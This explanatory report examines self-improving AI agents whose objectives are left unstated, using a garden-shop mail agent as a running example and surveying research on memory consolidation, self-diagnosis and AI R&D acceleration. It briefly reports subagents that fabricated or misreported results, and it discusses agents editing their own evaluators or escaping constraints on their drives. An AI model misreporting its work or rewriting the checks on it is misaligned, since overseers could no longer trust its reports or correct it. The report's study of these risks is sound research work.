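# Self-improving AI agents and whether their objectives can be left unspecified

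## What a self-improving agent is and where its objective can sit

A self-improving agent is an AI program that makes lasting changes to itself to do its work better later. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". By the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat had built EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea a mathematical form with the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite helps. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* and note that earlier systems had to search through low-level code or raw numbers for a useful change, whereas a language model can now read and rewrite instructions in ordinary language.

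Most of this work gives the agent a target, such as a set of tests to pass or a game to win. The harder case is an agent that is told to improve but not what to improve at.

Suppose a mail-order garden tool shop has an agent that answers 200 customer messages a day and is idle for four hours each night. The owner lets it edit its own notes, tools and instructions, and adds an instruction to use the idle hours to make itself better. She doesn't say what "better" means, perhaps because it seems obvious to her.

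### The parts of an agent

The mail agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they don't change while it is used in the shop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the word "agent" only for a system that pursues a goal in a loop. The system observes something, chooses an action, observes the result and continues until it reaches a stopping condition. A model that only answers a single prompt is not an agent by this definition.

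The harness, which some researchers call the scaffold, is everything around the model that makes this loop possible. The mail agent's harness consists of the instructions on tone and refunds, its memory, which holds notes on past cases, the tools that look up an order or issue a refund, and the control code that gives the model the next message and ends tasks that run too long.

Ren and colleagues treat an agent as a pair, with θ for the weights and Σ for the harness. Self-improvement is an update that the agent itself brings about, either from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ or from Σₜ to Σₜ₊₁. Changes to the weights are slow and tend to be stable, and they can spread a gain across many kinds of task. Changes to the harness are faster and easier to reverse. The mail agent can change only Σ, so its owner can open its notes in the morning and delete a bad one, but whatever training put into θ stays the same from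 night to night.

### The loop, and three things people call improvement

Self-improvement usually runs through four steps. The agent finds a fault, proposes a change, tests it, and keeps or drops it.

Suppose fourteen customers in one week wrote a second time to ask where their refund was. Those repeat messages are a deficiency signal, which is evidence the agent can use to tell that it did something badly. It rereads its replies and finds that it promised refunds within five days when the bank takes ten, so it proposes adding a note with the ten-day figure. The system that proposes changes is called the improver. Here it is the agent itself, but it could be a second model. To test the note, the agent answers fifty old refund messages again with the note in place, and an evaluator scores the new replies against the old ones. The evaluator might be a checklist, another model, or the owner.

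The last step is to apply an acceptance rule, which determines whether the change stays. If E is the evaluator's score, the simplest rule keeps the changed harness Σ′ when E(Σ′) > E(Σ) and otherwise goes back to Σ. The next night starts from the version that was kept. An agent doesn't have to go through all four steps. One that writes a note and starts using it at once skips the test, but it still has an acceptance rule, which is to keep every change.

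People use "self-improvement" for at least three different things, and the mail agent can do all of them. It can draft a reply, reread it and add a missing order number before sending. This improves the reply but doesn't change the agent. Chen and colleagues sort methods by how long their effects last, and corrections like this one last only until the task ends, while changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely. The refund note is a lasting change, and only lasting changes count as self-improvement in the strict sense.

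Recursive self-improvement also requires the changed agent to make the next change, and the earlier gain can make it better at doing so. Suppose the mail agent removes one kind of fault a night. After thirty nights it has removed thirty, but the thirtieth was no easier to remove than the first. Now suppose that on the tenth night it also rewrites its own instructions for reviewing old mail, and from the eleventh night on it removes two kinds of fault a night. After thirty nights it has removed fifty, and the extra twenty come from a change to how it makes changes.

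Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, another survey with the same main title, arguing that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursion. In this preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, they find systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. They find no proof of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The mail agent's jump from one repair a night to two would be consistent with these findings, since it happened once and the shop has a limited number of kinds of fault to remove.

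Another distinction matters more for an agent with no stated goal. Chen and colleagues separate bounded refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. Bounded refinement can converge, and an outsider can check whether it worked, but open-ended improvement has no finished state. The owner's one-line instruction does not specify which kind she has asked for. If the agent may edit the checklist that scores its replies, she may have asked for open-ended improvement without noticing.

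### Four places where an objective can sit

Here, an objective is whatever ranks one outcome above another when the agent chooses a change or decides to keep it. Nobody needs to have written it down. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as getting better according to some evaluator, and they trace the failures of self-evaluation to this dependence on an evaluator. They admit that their classification of methods takes the objective as given and cannot record whether it is still the right one. Nobody has given the mail agent an objective, so we go through the parts of the system to see which of them could supply one.

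The acceptance rule is the easiest to overlook because it looks like bookkeeping. Suppose the shop's programmer set it to keep a change only if the agent still handles every old test message at least as well as before. That rule puts avoiding regressions above everything else, so it rejects a note that improves forty replies and worsens one. A rule that compared average scores would have kept the same note.

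The evaluator is the more familiar place for the objective. If it counts replies per hour, the agent's notes will over time lead it to write short replies. If it is a second model that grades politeness, the notes will lead the agent to write polite replies, whether or not the refund arrives. The evaluator can also be a person whom nobody thinks of as part of the system. EURISKO was a program that appeared to improve its own rules. Ren and colleagues, following an argument Schmidhuber made in 1987, note that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. The user's judgment therefore determined much of what counted as "better" for EURISKO.

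If the test is removed and the rule is set to keep every change, the agent will still do something with its four hours. What it does then depends on the model's dispositions, the tendencies it got in training to produce one kind of output over another. A model asked how a mail agent could improve will produce a list, and the order of that list is a ranking. It might put warmer greetings first and a repair to the order-lookup tool ninth. Dispositions matter even with a good evaluator, since an evaluator can score only the changes it receives. Chen and colleagues make a related point about AI systems that do research: stronger checks help verify results, but choosing "what deserves evaluation at all" is a separate problem that comes first.

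The last place an objective can sit is in the agent's surroundings. Customers thank it, complain or fall silent, and these responses end up in the records it reads at night. If it keeps the habits that came before a thank-you, customers' gratitude has become its objective, though no customer meant to set one. The owner has a similar but slower influence, because she selects among versions of the agent. She may switch it off when complaints rise, or copy its notes to a second shop when she likes the results. Customers and the owner respond to the agent at work, sometimes weeks later, whereas an evaluator scores a proposed change before the agent keeps it.

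These four can favour different changes. Suppose the agent proposes offering a ten per cent voucher in every reply to a complaint. A politeness judge scores the new replies higher, but an acceptance rule with a cap on costs rejects them. Without the cap, the vouchers go out and pleased customers send thank-you messages that confirm the change, until some customers learn that complaining earns a voucher and complaints rise. The model's dispositions also led the agent to propose a voucher instead of investigating why parcels arrive late.

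If the owner says nothing, the objective is unspecified in the sense that nobody has stated it to the agent, but something in or around the system still ranks the changes. An agent would have no objective at all only if all four places were empty, which would take something like random edits kept at random. It is hard to see why anybody would want that. The practical risk is that the changes are ranked by a part of the system that nobody chose for the purpose.

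### How things stood in late 2026

The self-improvement loops used in practice are mostly modest. The largest group in the survey by Chen and colleagues, with 393 papers, is improvement during deployment, which includes corrected answers and changes to notes, skills and tools. They also call it the most widely deployed. In nearly all the work they cover, scoring is automatic, but people audit the results and decide what goes into use. The survey is a sample, though, and it covers work inside the leading AI companies only through what those companies publish.

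That is a real gap, because recursion would matter most at the companies. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found in October 2026 that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research and that several leading developers report that AI generates most of their new code. But no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They could not tell how much all this speeds up the work, since the developers do not report it systematically.

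A month later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an estimate for one company. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). The benchmark scores behind this estimate give 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, which is wider than that interval, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica,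 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its speed. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it, but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but his objection concerns computing power for researchers' experiments. His model makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles its experimental compute, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only about 1.46. The argument depends on Anthropic having scaled up its experimental compute, which Tadepalli says it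 had a strong incentive to do.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared this threshold met on 10 November, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has seen in current ones. The Indian Express notes that human researchers remain in control for now, and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as a research assistant. People therefore still supply much of the direction in the most advanced case on public record, so a doubled pace there is weak evidence about what an agent does when it has to find its own direction.

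The loop begins with a fault, so the report first covers how an agent finds one, then what it can do in idle time and how it can prepare for needs that nobody has listed. Next, it covers whether "better" means anything without a stated objective and what agents did when people ran them without one. After that, it covers how to decide which changes to keep, what happens when the agent judges itself or begins to pursue something else, and where to set limits.

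## How an agent finds its own deficiencies

Suppose the mail agent gets 20 of its 200 daily messages wrong. Customers complain about five of these mistakes. Three more begin with a tool error, such as an order lookup that returns nothing, and the error stays in the log. The other twelve produce neither a complaint nor a logged error. The agent can therefore find only eight mistakes in its records, and would estimate its error rate at 4% when the true rate is 10%.

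Some of the twelve customers give up and buy their next spade elsewhere. Others gain from the mistake and have no reason to write, such as a customer who receives twice the refund the shop owed her. If the agent repaired every fault it could see, its log would show no faults, but it would still get twelve messages a day wrong.

Researchers have built agents around several kinds of deficiency signal, and each kind catches different mistakes.

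### Having no next step

Agents built with Soar, a framework that dates from the early 1980s, detect a deficiency when they get stuck. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how such an agent chooses what to do. Some rules propose actions, which Soar calls operators, other rules rate them, and a fixed procedure picks one. If the procedure cannot pick, the agent has reached an impasse. This can happen because no rule proposed an operator or because the ratings don't decide between several. An impasse also arises when the agent has chosen an operator but doesn't know how to carry it out.

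Soar then opens a substate, a separate workspace in which the goal is to resolve the impasse. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that the substate records why the agent got stuck, so the agent has a specific problem to reason about. The agent might simulate each option and compare the results. When it finds an answer, Soar turns the reasoning into a new rule, a step called chunking. According to *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, the new rule produces the answer directly in similar situations later, and the impasse doesn't come up.

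Suppose the mail agent is built this way. A customer reports cracked shears, the rules propose a refund and a replacement, and nothing ranks one above the other. In the substate, the agent compares costs and chooses a replacement, and from then on it replaces all cracked shears. If the owner would have preferred refunds, the agent has learned a mistake, and the impasse that could have drawn attention to it will no longer occur.

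Whether an impasse occurs depends on what the programmer wrote. According to the Soar manual, if the ratings mark several operators as equally acceptable, Soar picks one at random. So the same cracked shears would cause an impasse in one program and a random choice in another. False alarms also occur, because Soar can't distinguish an operator that takes a long time to finish from one the agent can't carry out.

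*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of how the older designs relate to current ones, describes Soar's impasses as typed, meaning that each is labeled with the kind of failure. A language model has nothing like this built in. If asked whether to refund or replace the shears, it will nearly always answer, even with no basis for choosing. Its harness would have to create the impasse, for example by making the agent quote the shop policy behind each reply and stop when it finds none.

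### Broken expectations and failed tools

An agent can be wrong without getting stuck, and some systems carry on as if nothing had happened when things go wrong. In 2005, Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis proposed the metacognitive loop for such systems. The agent keeps expectations about how its own work should go. When something violates one of them, the agent notes the anomaly and assesses what kind of problem it is and how much it matters. It then chooses and carries out a response, such as ignoring the anomaly, asking for help or relearning a skill.

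Suppose the mail agent tells a customer that her refund will arrive on Thursday and expects not to hear from her again, but she writes on Friday. The agent can easily note that she wrote, but assessing why is harder. If a bank holiday delayed the refund, the agent should do nothing. If the payment failed, it should send the payment again. If its note about how long banks take is wrong, it should rewrite the note. An agent that notes well but assesses badly could rewrite a correct note because of a bank holiday.

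The loop also needs somebody, or some earlier learning, to supply the expectations. Without one about second messages, Friday's email is just another email.

Tool errors and failed tests work similarly, except that another person wrote down the expectation in advance. The order-lookup tool returns an error because a programmer defined what a valid order number looks like. A test fails when the result doesn't match the answer its author recorded. Current agents use these signals well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on research projects for six days and handled almost every technical fault themselves. In one run, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. The agents failed to get past only one obstacle, a bug in their own harness, which the researchers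 patched. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get caught in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

An agent sees a tool error immediately, and the error often points to its cause. The mail agent would probably eliminate its three tool errors a day before its other mistakes.

### Learning that stalls, and patterns across records

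In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later designed the Gödel machine, proposed a curiosity signal that rewards an agent for getting better at predicting. A simpler reward for finding large prediction errors could keep the agent watching random static forever, because static never becomes predictable. An agent rewarded for progress soon gets no reward from static and moves on to something it can learn.

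Suppose the mail agent gets 40% of its estimates for late parcels wrong every month, while its error rate on spare parts has dropped from 30% to 20%. The curiosity signal directs it to spare parts. That may be right if the courier's delays are random. But the error rate on late parcels could be just as flat because the agent has no access to the courier's tracking page, which would be the most useful fault to fix.

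Other faults show up only across many records. Suppose one of the twelve silent mistakes each day is a recommendation for the wrong saw blade. Each exchange ends politely and looks fine on its own. After a month there are 30 such customers, and only 2 have ordered again, compared with 12 in every 30 other customers. An agent could find this by comparing groups of records, usually between sessions. But the comparison assumes both groups should reorder at the same rate. If people who own saws rarely need a second blade, the agent has found a difference between customers rather than a fault.

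### AERA, an agent that learns from surprise

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) combines several of these signals in one architecture, called AERA. It is built for underspecified circumstances, where the designers cannot describe beforehand everything the system will meet. AERA starts from a small seed that its designers write. The seed contains drives, which are permanent top-level goals such as "keep operating successfully". No sensor can observe that such a drive has succeeded, so the designers also write top-level models that link each drive to something observable, like a reward from the owner.

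AERA learns most of its other models from experience. A model is a small rule of the form "when A happens, B follows". AERA can run it forwards to predict B after seeing A, or backwards to turn a goal of B into a subgoal of A. It builds new models only when a prediction fails or when a goal succeeds without any model having predicted it. It then searches its recent inputs for a possible cause, on the rough assumption that what came before an event may have caused it.

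Many of these guesses will be wrong, so AERA scores every model:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

A new model whose only prediction was correct scores 0.5, while one that has been right 90 times out of 100 scores 0.89. The extra 1 in the denominator stops a new model from displacing a proven one after a lucky prediction. If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, its predictions no longer influence other models, but AERA keeps checking them in case its reliability recovers. If its reliability falls below a second threshold, AERA deletes it.

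AERA never has time for all the reasoning it could do, so it constantly ranks its jobs. A job pairs one input with one model. For a prediction, the priority is:

priority = urgency of the input × likelihood of the input × utility of the model

Utility reflects the most valuable unmet goal that the model helps pursue. If the mail agent worked like this, a message about a refund due within the hour might have an urgency of 0.9 and a question about next spring's catalogue 0.2. Both messages have certainly arrived, so their likelihood is 1. If both models have a utility of 0.5, the priorities are 0.45 and 0.10, so the agent handles the refund first. When computing power runs short, the catalogue question waits, and AERA may eventually drop it.

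AERA assigns learning its own priority. For a failed prediction, this priority depends on how far the success rate for that kind of prediction has fallen below its best level. Learning gets priority if the rate drops from 90% to 70%, but none if the rate has always been 70%, even though the system is wrong just as often. By this rule, AERA would neglect a fault that had been in the mail agent since its first day.

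Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype, S1, on interviews between two people in a virtual room. S1 watched, then took over either role. Its seed included basic commands such as grabbing and pointing, some categories of sensory data and a goal of pleasing the interviewer, which meant getting a "thank you" or a new question. In the first experiment, the interviewer asked for cubes and spheres to go to particular places on a table, and S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns. In the second, the two people discussed recycling with a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 was given no grammar. It watched for about 20 hours, or roughly 8,000 turns. Nivel and colleagues found no errors in S1's subsequent behaviour in either experiment. When one interviewee deliberately talked for too long, S1 interrupted because it predicted the interview would overrun.

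S1 learned a lot from a small seed, but the test conditions were favorable. The two people it watched were its developers, and it later talked to one of them. Nivel and colleagues also let it watch until it could predict all the main types of event, and they judged the results from videos and a statistical comparison of timing patterns. They concede that S1 learns only from surprise, has trouble with hidden causes and lacks the curiosity to run its own experiments. An agent like this would learn nothing from the mail agent's twelve silent mistakes unless it had predicted something that then failed to happen.

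AERA's circumstances were underspecified, but its designers specified its objective by writing its drives. They also ruled out any rewriting of the part that manages those drives, because a system that could change its motivations might get around its constraints.

### Where the standard of correctness comes from

An impasse depends on the programmer's preferences, and a surprise depends on what the agent predicted. An agent can find contradictions in its own records without outside help, but a contradiction alone doesn't show whether there is a mistake or where it is. Suppose the mail agent told one customer that the warranty lasts one year and another that it lasts two. Both replies could be right, because the shop might give regular customers a longer warranty. The agent needs the warranty terms to find out whether either reply is wrong, and which.

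Complaints reflect the customers' standard for what counts as a fault. Suppose that, in addition to the five justified complaints, four customers a day complain because the agent correctly refused to refund a used mower blade. If the agent treats all nine complaints as faults, it will learn to refund used blades.

Someone who knows what the replies should say can find the silent mistakes by sampling, without waiting for a customer to notice them. On an ordinary day, 180 of the 200 replies are correct and 12 are silently wrong. If the owner checks 20 of these 192 at random, she will find 1.25 mistakes on average and has about a 74% chance of finding at least one. The agent could do the same check itself if it had the shop's policies in writing and could judge its own replies against them.

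### How well language models diagnose themselves

Early work on how agents find their own deficiencies used weaker models. In 2023, Shinn and colleagues introduced *Reflexion*, a method in which a language model that fails a task writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. This improved results on programming and other tasks, but the model generally relied on a test or its environment to find out that it had failed. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models asked to recheck their reasoning without outside feedback often did no better and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones.

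*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several signals available to a model while it works, including its confidence, the consistency of its answers, and feedback from tools, environments and users. The model can check the first two by itself. The mail agent, for example, could answer a warranty question five times and flag it for the owner if the answers differ. This would catch uncertainty or guesswork, but if the agent's notes contain the wrong warranty period, it will probably give the same wrong answer all five times.

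Kirgis and colleagues report that in their own benchmark tests, leading models have become more accurate but are still poor at telling whether they have succeeded at a task. They also cite an experiment similar to *Reflexion*, but with much newer models, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could write down lessons between rounds of a complex board game, yet did not improve even after 30 trials. This was only one game, but writing down lessons doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones.

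Models are better at finding errors when they know what to look for. In the six-day research runs, the main agent handed work to subagents, which made up or misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five.

### Research agents that could not change course

Those runs were mainly meant to test whether agents can do research when there is no simple score to raise. Kirgis and colleagues took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect a shift in the data that a certain kind of model receives. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model credit, computing power for experiments and access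 to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

Each agent could send drafts to a reviewing subagent that saw only the paper itself and the conference's review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it warned the agents about many of the faults that human experts found later. For instance, an expert complained that the five main personality traits in one study looked hand-picked, and the agent's reviewer had already said much the same.

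In response, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Neither abandoned its approach and started again, although both could have used subagents with no memory of the failed attempts. In the data-shift run, the agent tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. With more than a hundred hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist. That paper went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject". One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the original deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

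In terms of the metacognitive loop, the agents noted the problem but assessed it badly. Their reviews listed fatal objections alongside many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools. The guidance that followed was a long series of small repairs to papers that needed a new idea.

This can be read in other ways. The task required a paper and gave the agents no option to abstain, which may have pushed them towards publishing a negative result. A reviewer that rejects everything is weak evidence of self-diagnosis, because it might have rejected a good paper too. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement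 is near.

The main limitation is the very small sample of two papers. A rerun of the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness showed similar failings, although this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days and did work with a real shifted dataset. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, as a researcher because Anthropic had limited its research abilities. The team plans further runs with newer models, which may do better. The failure to change course is still the team's best-supported finding, since it is visible in the logs and doesn't depend on the graders' taste.

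In a task closer to the mail agent's nightly work, Fable 5 received the full logs after the pilot runs and was asked to edit the harness to prevent the same failures. It put too much weight on a single example, made sweeping changes and swapped rules in and out, none of which seemed to address the underlying problems. The mail agent has only eight visible mistakes a day to learn from, so it could easily do the same and rewrite its refund instructions because of one angry customer.

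## What an agent can do in idle time

During the day, the mail agent sees one message at a time while a customer waits for the answer. At night, it has four free hours and can compare all 200 conversations. It can use the time to work out answers for the next day, rewrite its notes or, if it has access, change its model's weights. Each of these depends on a guess about what customers will want tomorrow. The owner hasn't supplied that guess, so it has to come from elsewhere in the system.

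### One review from trigger to result

The simplest way to trigger a review is on a schedule. Suppose the mail agent's review starts at one in the morning. The agent has 140 notes, 12 of them written that day in a hurry between customers. Comparing every note with every other would mean 9,730 pairs, so the review needs a way to narrow the search. The MindMemOS Team's *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a method developed at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. The review starts with recent records that no earlier review has processed. For each one, it fetches the existing notes about the same person, product or event and works only on that group.

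Suppose one of the 12 new notes and four older ones are about a hedge trimmer. The system first calls a language model to look for problems in this cluster. Two notes give the same blade length in different words, so one is a duplicate. Two others contradict each other on whether the warranty is one year or two. The fifth records that a customer disliked the packaging, which the model may classify as low-value. The system then checks that the notes involved in each problem are about the same subject and that there is enough evidence to act.

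A second call plans the changes, which can include merging, updating, archiving or linking notes. For the warranty, the agent needs to check the conversations behind the two notes. If the one-year figure dates from March and the two-year figure from a manufacturer's letter in September, it can keep the two-year note and archive the other. If the order of events is unclear, MindMemOS gives priority to a change that destroys nothing, such as linking the two notes.

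To find a repeated mistake, an agent usually has to reread its conversations, because it doesn't write notes about mistakes it failed to notice. MindMemOS has a separate process that searches recent sessions for places where a user corrected the agent, and sorts the corrections by how long they should last. If a customer wants one parcel sent to her office, the correction applies only to that delivery, so the agent should store nothing. If she wants heavy items sent there every time, the agent should store that preference along with the condition. If she has moved house, the agent should permanently replace her old address with the new one.

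The review then writes the new notes, links them to the records they came from, and marks the 12 records as done so the next review doesn't start from them again. A person may or may not approve the result before it takes effect. In Anthropic's version, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can have the changes take effect automatically or check them beforehand.

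At one point in this process, the language model applied a ranking that the owner never supplied, and rated the packaging complaint as low in value. But if half of all returned trimmers come back because they arrived scratched, that complaint was the most useful of the five notes.

### Working out answers in advance

*Sleep-time Compute*, a 2025 paper by Lin, Snell and colleagues from the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a different use of idle time. A model normally receives background material c and a question q together, and reasons about both while the user waits. In the paper's method, the model receives c alone beforehand and writes an expanded version, c′, that includes conclusions likely to be needed. When the question arrives, the model answers from q and c′, with much less reasoning.

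Suppose the courier announces in the evening that a depot holding 40 of the shop's parcels has flooded. Overnight, the mail agent can work out a new delivery date for each parcel. When a customer asks in the morning where her rake is, the agent only has to look up the date.

Lin and colleagues tested advance preparation on mathematical word problems by letting a model study the facts in each problem before it saw the question. Once it had the question, the model needed about a fifth of the usual computation to reach the same accuracy. More preparation also raised accuracy, by up to 13% on one set of problems and up to 18% on a harder one.

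Preparation helped more when the question was more predictable, which Lin and colleagues measured by the probability a language model assigned to the question, given the facts. After a flood at the depot, "Where is my parcel?" is very predictable. A question about whether a fence paint harms newts is hard to predict, and having 40 delivery dates ready won't help the agent answer it. The prediction therefore acts as an objective, because it determines which customers get faster and better answers.

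Working out the delivery dates barely counts as self-improvement in the strict sense, because the dates are useless once the parcels have arrived and the agent is no better at dealing with the next flood. If the agent also writes down how it worked out the dates, it has made a lasting change, which is what the designs below do.

### Rewriting memory

Anthropic calls its version of memory review "dreaming". The company announced it on 6 May 2026 for Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents (Horne, *Claude’s latest AI trick sounds weirdly human*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, dreaming runs as a background job that reads an existing store of memories and up to 100 past sessions. It removes duplicates and outdated entries, looks for recurring errors and methods that worked, and builds a new store from the results,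 leaving the old one intact.

If each customer message is its own session, 100 sessions cover half a day of the mail agent's work. A person or a rule has to choose which half of the day the job reads, or the job has to run twice to cover all of it.

*Auto-Dreamer* takes a harder line on old notes. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, start from the observation that in most memory systems a note survives unless the system explicitly deletes it, so clutter builds up by default. In their design, a note survives only if the review writes it again. Every k sessions, the system collects a working region R, which contains the notes written since the last review and the older notes that the agent looked up in the meantime. A second model, the consolidator, reads R and can go back to the original sessions behind each note. It then writes a replacement set S, and the memory B becomes:

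B* = (B without R) + S

Suppose the mail agent has 140 notes, including the 12 new ones, and used 28 of the older ones that day. R then holds 40 notes. If the consolidator condenses them into 15, the memory shrinks to 115 notes, and the 100 outside R are unchanged. Anything the consolidator left out of the 15 is gone from the agent's memory, although the log of the original session still exists.

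So the consolidator has to know what is worth writing again. Ye and colleagues taught it by trial and error. During training it produces several replacement sets for the same notes, and an agent whose weights don't change attempts a group of test tasks with each set. The reward for a set is:

reward = U(S) + α × (U(S) − average U with some notes hidden)

U is the agent's average score on the test tasks, and α sets how much the second part counts. If the agent scores 0.90 with all 15 notes and averages 0.84 when the system hides a few at random, the 0.06 difference is a bonus for notes that matter. When the notes duplicate each other, hiding some barely changes the score, so the bonus is close to zero. If some of the notes are wrong, hiding them can raise the score, which turns the bonus into a penalty.

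Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator only on ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. The agent completed 41.1% of tasks there, 7 points more than with the best competing memory system, with a memory one-twelfth the size. Without further training, the consolidator also led in two other environments, scoring 60.2% on household tasks in another text game and 52.3% on tasks on imitation websites. This is good evidence that what it learned about note-taking carries over. But all three test environments score the agent on finishing its task, and a shop's customers don't provide such scores. In the shop, the consolidator would keep the kind of note that helped it finish experiments, even if the owner would keep different ones.

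The objective comes from a different source in each design. *Auto-Dreamer* has an evaluator, and its designers chose the tasks. The dreaming step in MindMemOS relies on the language model's judgment and the instructions its developers wrote. MindMemOS's best-known result, 94.03% on a test of memory for long conversations, belongs to the whole system, so it is weak evidence that this judgment is sound. Anthropic's dreaming can also be directed to organise memory around a specific task, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*. If the owner doesn't name a task, the model chooses.

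### What Anthropic found when it tested memory

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the problem that a model must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. The company published it in November with experiments on its Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own products, since it sells both the models and the dreaming feature, and all the press accounts of the results rely on its figures.

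One experiment used a database task from CL-Bench, a benchmark for learning over time, to test whether a model can draw rules from questions it got wrong. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, and Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 and 0.644. 杨 reports that the older Sonnet 4.6 wrote down unchecked guesses, while Opus 5 was the first model to complete the whole cycle and record rules it had verified. Telling a model to record only failures made the memory less useful.

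These scores compare performance with and without memory. They are evidence that notes help when a model finds out which answers were wrong, but they don't isolate what a model gains by rereading its notes in idle time.

For another experiment, Anthropic had Claude models play *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which the player earns badges by beating a series of opponents. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) has the details. Each model had a folder for its notes. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files, with almost a million characters, and had won one badge. Fable 5, which is more than a year newer, had written ten files with about 43,000 characters and had won four. (杨 counts nine files.)

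Sonnet 3.7 often opened a separate file for each battle, object and character. These notes went out of date as the game changed, and at one point the model spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had set for itself. It left out its money and its position on the map because it could read both off the screen.

Fable 5's badges don't show that short notes help, because it is a much stronger model and might well have won them with worse notes. Thomas also points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that each model had only one run, which is too few for a statistical comparison. A fairer test would run the same model with each folder of notes.

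Anthropic came closer to that in a case where Claude's notes were wrong. Later in the game, the player has to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east. Claude used a building beside the western entrance as a landmark, but had noted that it was on the east side. So whenever Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed. It fell off the same one-way ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave.

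Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same folder. The model compared its notes with the verbatim session log, found the mistake and corrected it. According to Qubit, it then went straight back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. This is a single example and gives no success rate, but it isolates the cause better than the badge comparison because the folder was the same apart from the review.

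In the largest experiment, Anthropic gave Claude about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May, and had it build a wiki of linked pages over many review sessions. According to IT之家, the wiki's score on 25 questions about the company rose from 13% after 2 sessions to 48% after 128. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) gives 53% for searching the original documents alone and 61% for search combined with the wiki. Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone scored below plain search, so it seems to have been most useful as an addition to the documents. But the eight-point gain from adding it to search is only two of the 25 questions.

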